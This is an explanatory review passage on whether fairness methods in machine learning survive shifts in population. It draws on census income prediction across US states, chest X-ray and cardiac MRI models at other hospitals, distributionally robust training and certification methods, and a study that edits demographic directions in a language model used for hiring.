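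Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units. This reduced the equalised odds gap there to almost zero and the accuracy gap to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, however, the equalised odds gap grew from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap reached 11.4 points. They had fitted the correction to a pattern of errors that was partly reversed in the cardiac units. Adjusting for demographic parity instead also removed the gap in the general units, but slightly widened it in the cardiac units.

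The correction changed only the model's final predictions, so this is not direct evidence about adversarial debiasing or DRO. A method that changes the network itself could transfer better. But any method that balances errors in one population depends on errors following a similar pattern in the next, unless it was designed to account for the shift.

### Fifty states and five years

In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues built new datasets from US census surveys so that researchers could test the same prediction in every state and in each year from 2014 to 2018. The main task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with race as the protected attribute and demographic parity as the fairness criterion. The models were boosted decision trees, not neural networks. The paper tested three fairness methods: LFR, an early form of fair representation learning; a method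 that applies fairness constraints during training; and separate thresholds for each group.

When models trained in one state were tested in another, accuracy and the parity gap could each go up or down unpredictably. A model whose thresholds gave parity in the state where it was trained often lost parity in others. The methods' effects also varied by state, even when models were trained and tested in the same one. LFR reduced the parity gap by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. Using separate thresholds to achieve parity lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others.

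Fairness was much more stable over time. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each later year. Accuracy fell slightly, but the parity gap hardly changed, whether they used one of the three methods or none. A method with stable results can still do little to reduce the gap. In a separate comparison on national data, LFR reduced the parity gap only from 17.7 points to 16.6, whereas separate thresholds reduced it to 0.3.

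Ding and colleagues leave open why time mattered less than place. The period was short and included no recession or pandemic, so the relationship between race, work and income may have changed little, whereas moving to another state can change it all at once. The result is weak evidence that fairness would last a decade or survive an economic shock.

If populations differ by place, a developer can correct the model separately in each place. When Ding and colleagues trained and adjusted a separate model for every state, overall accuracy was 80.2%, against 79.2% for one national model with national thresholds. Both approaches came within a point of parity across the country. But gaps that favour different groups in different states can cancel out in the national figure. Adjusting each state separately is designed to prevent those gaps, but it requires enough labelled data from each group in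 every state.

The same study casts doubt on how far results on Adult, a dataset used in many fairness experiments, apply to other data. In 1994, 76% of all people in the sample, 88% of Black people and 89% of women had incomes below Adult's $50,000 cut-off. A model can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. Ding and colleagues reconstructed the data with the actual incomes and moved the cut-off, which changed the base rates but not the people or their features. Enforcing parity reduced accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near $25,000 than with one near $50,000.

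### Chest X-rays at other hospitals

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial debiasing and group DRO under real distribution shifts. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic tasks, four protected attributes and six training methods. They tested the networks on five other collections, from California, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam. For each disease, they measured how much more often a network missed it in one group than in another. For the "no finding" task, they measured how often a network wrongly called a sick patient healthy.

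In Boston, the rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and an adversary with gradient reversal could each close this gap with little change in AUROC.

Fairness transferred much less reliably than accuracy. In all 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five combinations and below 0.5 in another three. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung with sex and race combined as the attribute, which means that networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

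Yang and colleagues trained one network on the Californian images, where it misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, opening a gap of 3.2 points. The new gap came from the larger increase in errors among women, so removing the original gap more thoroughly could not have prevented it.

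For each method, Yang and colleagues chose the network with the smallest fairness gap in Boston among those with an acceptable AUROC. They then compared its gap elsewhere with that of the fairest network they could have chosen with hindsight. Adversarial debiasing came closest to this benchmark on average over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Group DRO had also closed gaps in Boston, but it kept less of this advantage elsewhere than adversarial debiasing did.

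Yang and colleagues also compared ways of choosing a network using only the Boston data. Choosing the network whose representation leaked least about the protected attribute led to smaller fairness gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. They measured this leakage with a linear attacker, so a nonlinear one might still recover the attribute. The result suggests that developers who expect to use a network at a new site should check leakage as well as the fairness gap.

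The paper's p-values exaggerate the strength of these results. The p-value of 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ for the adversary against ordinary training comes from comparing 1,000 random resamples of each method's results, and more resamples would have made it smaller. The underlying evidence is 42 combinations that share the same five outside datasets. Only the Boston and Californian datasets record race, so the Californian dataset is the only outside test of how fairness by race transfers from Boston.

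This good result for an adversary seems to contradict Jones and colleagues partly because the two studies measured different things. Jones and colleagues measured accuracy within each group, while Yang and colleagues measured gaps between groups, which can shrink because one group gets worse results. Yang and colleagues did set a minimum AUROC, which limited how far overall performance could fall. They tested transfer only on chest X-rays, where separability is high and where removal did best in Jones and colleagues' experiments. New scanners and new patients also change how a disease looks, much like the presentation bias in the injected-bias experiments, where removal helped. If Parikh and colleagues are right that adversaries often mildly restrain training, that could also explain some of the gain.

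Yang and colleagues also made their tests easier than practice might be by choosing the decision threshold separately for each dataset. A new hospital could do this only with labelled images of its own. The gaps might have been different if they had kept the Boston threshold. When the researchers balanced the test data so that disease was equally common in every group, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained, so differences in base rates were not the only cause of unfairness.

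None of these studies compares all the main methods under the same shift. Yang and colleagues did not test separate thresholds for each group, while Ding and colleagues and Schrouff and colleagues did not test an adversary or group DRO. So far, threshold adjustments have kept their gains over a few years but often lost them between states, and similar adjustments have backfired between hospital units. On X-rays, adversarial removal kept more of its gains than the other methods tested. Newer datasets allow broader comparisons. *Face4FairShifts* (2025), for example, has 100,000 face images in four visual domains, annotated for 15 attributes.

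### Predicting the error before the move

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, explain why ordinary test scores can mislead developers about how a model will perform in a new population, even when the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not changed. The new population may include more people for whom the model performs poorly, and the test data may leave out many of those people because nobody recorded their outcomes. A bank, for instance, observes repayment only for the people it lends to.

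Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed ones. Salaried people make up 80% of applicants in the bank's home town but 40% in the next town. The bank knows the outcomes only for applicants it has lent to, who are 90% of its salaried applicants and 30% of its self-employed ones.

| | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Measured on the bank's past borrowers | 11.5% |
| True rate for all applicants in the home town | 14% |
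| True rate for all applicants in the next town | 22% |

The remedy is to weight each past borrower's loss by

(share of such people in the new town ÷ share in the home town) × (1 ÷ chance that the bank recorded their outcome).

A salaried borrower gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a self-employed one gets 3/0.3, or 10. Dividing the weighted total by the number of home-town applicants gives the correct 22%. The bank needs to know who applies in the next town, but not whether they would repay.

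Real applicants differ in many more ways than this, and developers have to estimate both parts of the weight. Ulichney and Coston therefore combine the weights with a second model that predicts the loss directly from a person's features, which reduces the effect of mistakes in either. On intensive care records from many hospitals, their method estimated the true error more accurately than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems. They estimated overall error, but a developer with enough data could make the same calculation for each group.

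The calculation requires that the recorded features account for who has a known outcome, and that every kind of person has some chance of having one. It also requires that people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in both populations. A change in base rate can break the last condition. In the shadow example, the chance that a patient with a shadow on the scan was sick rose from 79% to 90% in the second group. From unlabelled scans of the new population, a hospital could see that shadows had become more common, but not whether more patients were sick or more healthy patients had shadows. To find out, it would need to diagnose some of its new patients by other means.

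## Can a model be trained to stay fair after the population changes?

A developer can train a model to stay fair in a new population by deciding in advance which changes to allow for. Every method of this kind requires something to stay fixed, such as the kinds of people, the make-up of each group or the base rates. The guarantee no longer applies if the population changes more than the method allows, and ordinary differences between US states were enough to exceed the limits of one such guarantee. The alternative is to find out why a model serves one group worse and remove that cause.

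### Gaps hidden inside an average

A model can satisfy demographic parity overall and still violate it in every age group. Suppose men and women apply for loans with the same mix of ages, half of them under 40. A lender's model approves 70% of younger women, 30% of older women and 50% of men in both age groups, so both sexes have an approval rate of 50%. If the lender uses the same model in a town where 80% of the applicants of each sex are under 40, the approval rate rises to 62% for women and stays at 50% for men.

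Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *On the Fairness Road*, designed a method called ROAD to shrink these hidden gaps without anyone having to list the subgroups. It combines DRO with Zhang and colleagues' adversary, which guesses the protected attribute from the model's output. With f for the model, q for the adversary and wᵢ for the weight on person i, training looks for

min over f, max over w: (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) − λ[(1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(q(f(xᵢ)), aᵢ) + τ(1/n) Σ wᵢ log wᵢ].

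The weights affect only the fairness part of the objective. Because of the minus sign, maximising over them puts the most weight on people whose group the adversary predicts easily, so training focuses on making their group harder to predict. The adversary trains on unweighted data. The weights average 1 within each protected group, so they cannot concentrate the fairness penalty on the larger group.

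The last term is zero when all the weights are equal and grows as they spread apart. The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how far they can spread during training. In a simple version of the method, a person's weight is exp(−ℓ/τ) divided by the average of exp(−ℓ/τ) over the person's group, where ℓ is the adversary's loss for each person. In a group of two people with losses of 0.2 and 0.7, the weights are 1.05 and 0.95 at τ = 5, but 1.99 and 0.01 at τ = 0.1. In Grari and colleagues' experiments, the model ended up giving everyone the same prediction when the spread had no limit (τ = 0).

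The main version, which usually did better, uses a small network to calculate the weights from a person's features and group, so that similar people get similar weights. In one test, the researchers divided law school applicants into subgroups in 12 ways by age and sex, with race as the protected attribute. ROAD had the same accuracy as Zhang and colleagues' method (60%, against 72% with no fairness term), but its worst racial gap within a subgroup was smaller in 11 of the 12 divisions.

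They then trained models on the 1994 census data and tested them on census data from 2014 and 2015. On the 1994 test data, most methods had similar trade-offs between accuracy and equalised odds. On the later data, ROAD had better trade-offs than the five other methods, including Zhang and colleagues', even though the share of men fell from 66% in the training data to 53% in the later data. However, the curves show only the best results from a search over many settings, and these were apparently chosen using the later data, which a developer in 1994 would not have had.

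ROAD requires the protected attribute of everyone in the training data and a value for τ, which implicitly sets how small a subgroup it protects. It accounts for changes in the proportions of the kinds of people in the training data. It doesn't protect against the appearance of kinds of people missing from that data, or against changes in how the same people's data look.

### When only the group shares change

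Giguere, Metevier and colleagues developed a more cautious algorithm, Shifty, in 2022. The developer sets a fairness limit, an acceptable risk of breaking it, and a range for each group's share of the new population. Shifty trains a candidate model on part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's unfairness, assuming the least favourable shares in the range. It returns the model if that bound is within the fairness limit, and otherwise returns no model.

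Suppose the gap must not exceed 5 points, and the estimated worst-case gap is 2 points with a standard error of 2. The 95% upper limit is about 5.3 points, so Shifty returns no model. With four times as much test data and the same estimate, the standard error would be 1 point and the upper limit 3.6, so Shifty would return the model. Shifty can therefore return no model either because the model is unfair or because there is too little test data.

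The guarantee assumes that the groups' shares of the population change but the mix of features and labels within each group does not. If the developer is comparing these same groups, Schrouff and colleagues' conditions imply that the parity gap does not change, even without the guarantee. The guarantee is useful when the developer is comparing different groups, for example men and women when the age mix changes.

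Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, published in September, use the same assumption in a method called STABLE but also try to keep the overall rate of positive decisions steady. If r_B and r_G are the approval rates of Blues and Greens, and π is the Greens' share of applicants, the overall rate is

Φ(π) = r_B + π(r_G − r_B).

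For the original loan network, this falls from 60% when every applicant is Blue to 45% when every applicant is Green. The slope of the line is the parity gap. STABLE looks for an accurate model that satisfies

E[(Φ(π) − t)²] ≤ δ,

where t is a target rate and the average is over a range of shares that the developer chooses. The left side equals (r_G − r_B)² × Var(π) plus the squared distance between the average rate and the target, so the condition limits both the parity gap and the drift from the target. A lender that approves 30% of each group has perfect parity but would be 22.5 points below a target of 52.5%. This matters to an organisation with a fixed capacity, such as a welfare office that can investigate only so many people.

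Group DRO allows for the same mixtures of groups, but minimises the highest loss instead of the variation in decisions. STABLE trains 30 logistic regressions, each on data reweighted to a different group share, and finds the best way to average their predictions. It also includes two predictors that give everyone the same answer and, in most experiments, 20 models trained on data with flipped labels. Because STABLE uses logistic regressions, its results are not evidence about neural networks.

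In the main test of a real population change, Taturyan and colleagues trained models on data from 80,000 Californians to predict high incomes, with race as the protected attribute. They then tested the models in 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents were white.

| | Accuracy | Average parity gap | Largest distance from target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
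| Fairness constraint in training | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Adjusted predictions | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

STABLE stayed closest to its target rate and was slightly more accurate than the others. Its parity gap was no better than that of adjusted predictions, whose average varied by about 2 points between runs. The researchers also chose STABLE's range of shares using three further states and the same measure as in the last column, which gave it some advantage.

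The assumption that only the group shares change did not hold across these states, because people of the same race have different jobs and incomes in different states. The setting used here should have limited the parity gap to 1 point, apart from sampling error, but the gap averaged 5.2 points in the other states. Under the paper's theorem, the overall rate should also have stayed within about 0.7 points of the target, but it was 1.5 points away in one state.

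Shifty's figures suggest that its model predicts a low income for nearly everyone, which makes parity easy to guarantee. On the Adult and COMPAS data, Shifty returned no model in up to five of ten runs at some settings. Its accuracy on COMPAS stayed close to 50%.

### Auditing every nearby distribution

ROAD and STABLE change how much each person in the data counts. Another approach lets people's features change, and measures the size of the change by its Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. Suppose three applicants have incomes of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, and three later applicants have $22,000, $30,000 and $43,000. The least movement that turns the first set into the second raises the lowest income by $2,000, leaves the middle one unchanged and raises the highest by $3,000. The distance is the average movement, about $1,700, or in the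 strictest version the largest single movement, $3,000.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, use this distance to audit a trained model. The audit calculates the model's largest fairness gap among all distributions within a distance δ of the data, and the model passes if that gap is at most ε. The same calculation can also be a constraint in training.

The worst-case gap is simple to calculate when δ limits how far each person can move. Suppose a move of less than δ would be enough for the original loan network to approve three of the Blues it had refused and to refuse four of the Greens it had approved. In the worst case, the network approves 63 of the 100 Blues and 41 of the 100 Greens, so the gap grows from 15 points to 22.

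Small groups are harder to certify. In this version of the audit, a model is sure to pass if

|gap| + (share of people within δ of the decision boundary) ÷ (share of the smaller group) ≤ ε.

With a gap of 2 points and 1% of people near the boundary, the left side is 4 points if the groups are equal in size, 12 if the smaller group is a tenth of the population, and 52 if it is a fiftieth. The condition is cautious because it allows for everyone near the boundary being in the smaller group. If δ limits the average movement instead, the worst case starts with the decisions that change the gap most per unit of distance moved. These decisions tend to be in the smaller group, where each one has more effect on the approval rate.

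The researchers tested the audit on applications for home equity loans. They drew 1,000 applicants, trained a support vector machine, calculated its worst-case gap and compared that with the gap on the full dataset, then repeated this 10,000 times. The worst-case gap was usually larger, as the theory predicts. Because the sample and the full dataset came from the same population, this shows that the audit allows for sampling error, but it doesn't test how well the audit predicts unfairness in a new population.

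A developer has to decide how to measure the distance between two applicants and how far the new population could be from the old one. Ehyaei and colleagues also treat each person's group and label as fixed, which fixes each group's size and base rate. The audit therefore doesn't cover a gap in base rates between training and use, like the one in Amsterdam's welfare model, however large δ is.

### Small changes to every input

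The strictest version of the Wasserstein distance, which lets each person's features move a little, is closely related to the other meaning of adversarial training, in which a developer trains a model on altered inputs. The aim is to find

min over θ: E[max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε: ℓ(θ; (x + d, y))],

where d is a change to the input and ε is the largest change allowed. For each example, the software usually takes several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the model on the result. This is projected gradient descent (PGD).

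In *To Be Robust or to Be Fair* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training widens the differences in accuracy between classes of images. An invented example shows how this can happen. A measurement follows a bell curve in each of two classes, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 2 in class A, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in class B. The best threshold is −0.24, which misclassifies 35% of class A and 11% of class B. If the developer assumes that every measurement could move by 0.5 towards the other class, the best threshold becomes −0.68. On unaltered measurements, this misclassifies 44% of class A and 5% of class B. The average error rises by only about one point, but the gap grows from 24 points to 39. The threshold moves away from class B because its cases lie closer together, and more of class A is misclassified as a result.

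These are classes, not groups of people, but a group with more members in the harder class would lose more accuracy. Sooksatra and Rivas reported in the same year that training on altered inputs could also increase unfairness in the Adult data, using a measure based on equalised odds.

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) measured how much protection against altered inputs a model keeps when its unfairness is limited. They again used the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, and allowed changes to only six numerical columns, including age and weekly hours. They limited the squared difference between men's and women's average scores on the altered training data. Their middle limit, 0.015, corresponds to a difference of about 0.12 in average scores.

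The table shows results for a small neural network when test inputs could change by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on low earners.

| | Balanced accuracy, original inputs | Balanced accuracy, altered inputs | Parity gap, altered inputs | True positive rate, men minus women, altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.3% | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
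| Training on altered inputs | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| The same, with fairness limit | 74.3% | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

Training on altered inputs prevented most of the damage from the alterations, including the growth of the parity gap. However, it barely reduced the 18.6-point gap that an ordinary model already had on the original inputs. The fairness limit roughly halved the gap and kept most of the protection against alterations.

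At the strictest limit, 0.005, the network's parity gap fell to 2.9 points and its balanced accuracy on altered inputs fell to 67.0%, still higher than with ordinary training. A logistic regression reached a gap of 0.3 points, but its balanced accuracy fell to 59.0%, below the 64.1% of an ordinarily trained one, so it lost all its protection against altered inputs.

Enforcing parity also worsened equal opportunity. The network had identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, but this reversed, and at the strictest limit its true positive rate was 22.5 points higher for women. At the middle limit, on original inputs, the parity gap narrowed mostly because the share of men predicted to have a high income fell by 6.4 points. The share of women rose by only 1.8 points.

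Rivas and Frank did not train a model with the fairness limit on unaltered inputs alone, so we cannot tell how much of any loss in performance comes from the fairness limit itself and how much from combining it with robustness. Across the three random splits of the data, the difference in true positive rates varied by about five points. The developer must also know which inputs can change and by how much. Applicants in a new town may also differ in occupation and marital status, but this method held both fixed.

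### Cropping a scan to the heart

A repair aimed at a known cause of unfairness needs less information about the new population, provided the cause is the same there. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) tested such a repair on networks that outline the heart in magnetic resonance scans. Doctors use measurements from these outlines to guide treatment. The group had earlier found that the differences between Black and white people's scans that most affected the networks were mainly outside the heart.

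The researchers deliberately built a very unbalanced training set from UK Biobank, a large health research database, with scans from 4,221 white people and 15 Black people. They tried oversampling, which repeated the scans from the 15 Black people so that each batch had equal numbers of Black and white people. They also tried cropping, in which one network locates the heart and a second outlines it on the cropped image. For a test outside UK Biobank, they used 84 patients with suspected high blood pressure at St Thomas' Hospital in London.

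The scores are median Dice scores, which measure how well two outlines overlap, where 1 is a perfect match. The gaps differ slightly from the differences between the rounded scores.

| | UK Biobank, white / Black | Gap | St Thomas', white / Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 / 0.846 | 0.050 | 0.886 / 0.879 | 0.007 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 / 0.891 | 0.003 | 0.885 / 0.872 | 0.012 |
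| Cropping | 0.959 / 0.937 | 0.021 | 0.917 / 0.903 | 0.014 |
| Cropping and oversampling | 0.958 / 0.941 | 0.016 | 0.928 / 0.920 | 0.008 |

Oversampling almost closed the gap in UK Biobank, while group DRO closed about half of it. At St Thomas', oversampling alone slightly lowered both groups' scores and slightly widened the gap. Cropping raised both groups' scores in both datasets.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a repair based on the cause can avoid the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The outside results support this for accuracy but provide little evidence about fairness, because the ordinary network's gap at St Thomas' was small and not statistically significant. Cropping alone doubled that gap, but with only 30 white and 54 Black patients, differences of this size could easily be chance. A better test would use a hospital where the ordinary network does clearly worse for one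 group.

Cropping scans to the heart needs no data from the new hospital, but the developer must know that the misleading features lie outside the heart, and the first network must still find the heart in scans from other machines.

### More data from other hospitals

Developers often assume that a model does badly for a group because its training data include too few members of that group. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested whether adding data helps, using intensive care records from 12 US hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group at the first hospital.

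Adding data affected groups differently. At one hospital, extra data from any source made a logistic regression more accurate for Black and white patients but less accurate for patients recorded as "other". At another, overall accuracy improved while accuracy for Black patients sometimes fell considerably. More data from the same hospital could also reduce accuracy for a group, so differences between hospitals were not the only cause.

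The researchers then tested three rules for choosing which data to add. The rules favoured the hospital with the largest share of patients from the group, the one with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients looked most similar. The researchers measured similarity by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart. None of the rules reliably predicted which data would help the group. Each test set had only 400 patients, so some of the variation in the results is probably noise. If 40 of those patients belonged to a group and the model was 85% accurate for them, the standard error of that accuracy would be nearly 6 percentage points.

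A better guide was the difference between the share of a group that the model predicted to be positive and the group's true base rate. Groups with a larger difference had lower accuracy. Part of this relationship is guaranteed, because the size of the difference, |p − q|, cannot exceed the group's error rate, which is the rule behind Zhao and Gordon's theorem. The relationship is still a reason to check base rates before adding data. Tan and colleagues found that combining added data with recalibration worked best for the groups. Both steps require labelled patient data from the hospital that will use the model, which a developer may not have before the move.

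### Editing demographic directions in a hiring model

In their 2025 study of hiring, which included the test with college alumni networks, Karvonen and Marks looked inside language models for a cause of bias. In simple tests, telling a model not to discriminate had seemed enough to remove bias from its decisions about which job applicants to interview. The instruction stopped working when they added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or a requirement to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men.

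The researchers then applied a linear form of concept erasure. They used a simple artificial dataset to calculate the directions in each model's internal representations that separated the races and the sexes. While the model read a résumé, they set its representations to a neutral value along those directions. The differences in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5, with little loss of general ability. The directions still worked with the realistic prompts, so the experiment tested transfer to a new decision setting, but not to a new population of applicants.

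This repair doesn't require forecasting who will apply, but it assumes that the model represents race and sex along much the same directions in the new setting. Linear editing can also leave nonlinear traces of race and sex that a model might use. Equal interview rates for matched résumés are a narrower goal than accurate hiring, and judging accuracy would require evidence of how applicants performed in the job. An employer needs access to the model's internal numbers to make the edit, so one that uses a closed commercial model would depend on the provider.
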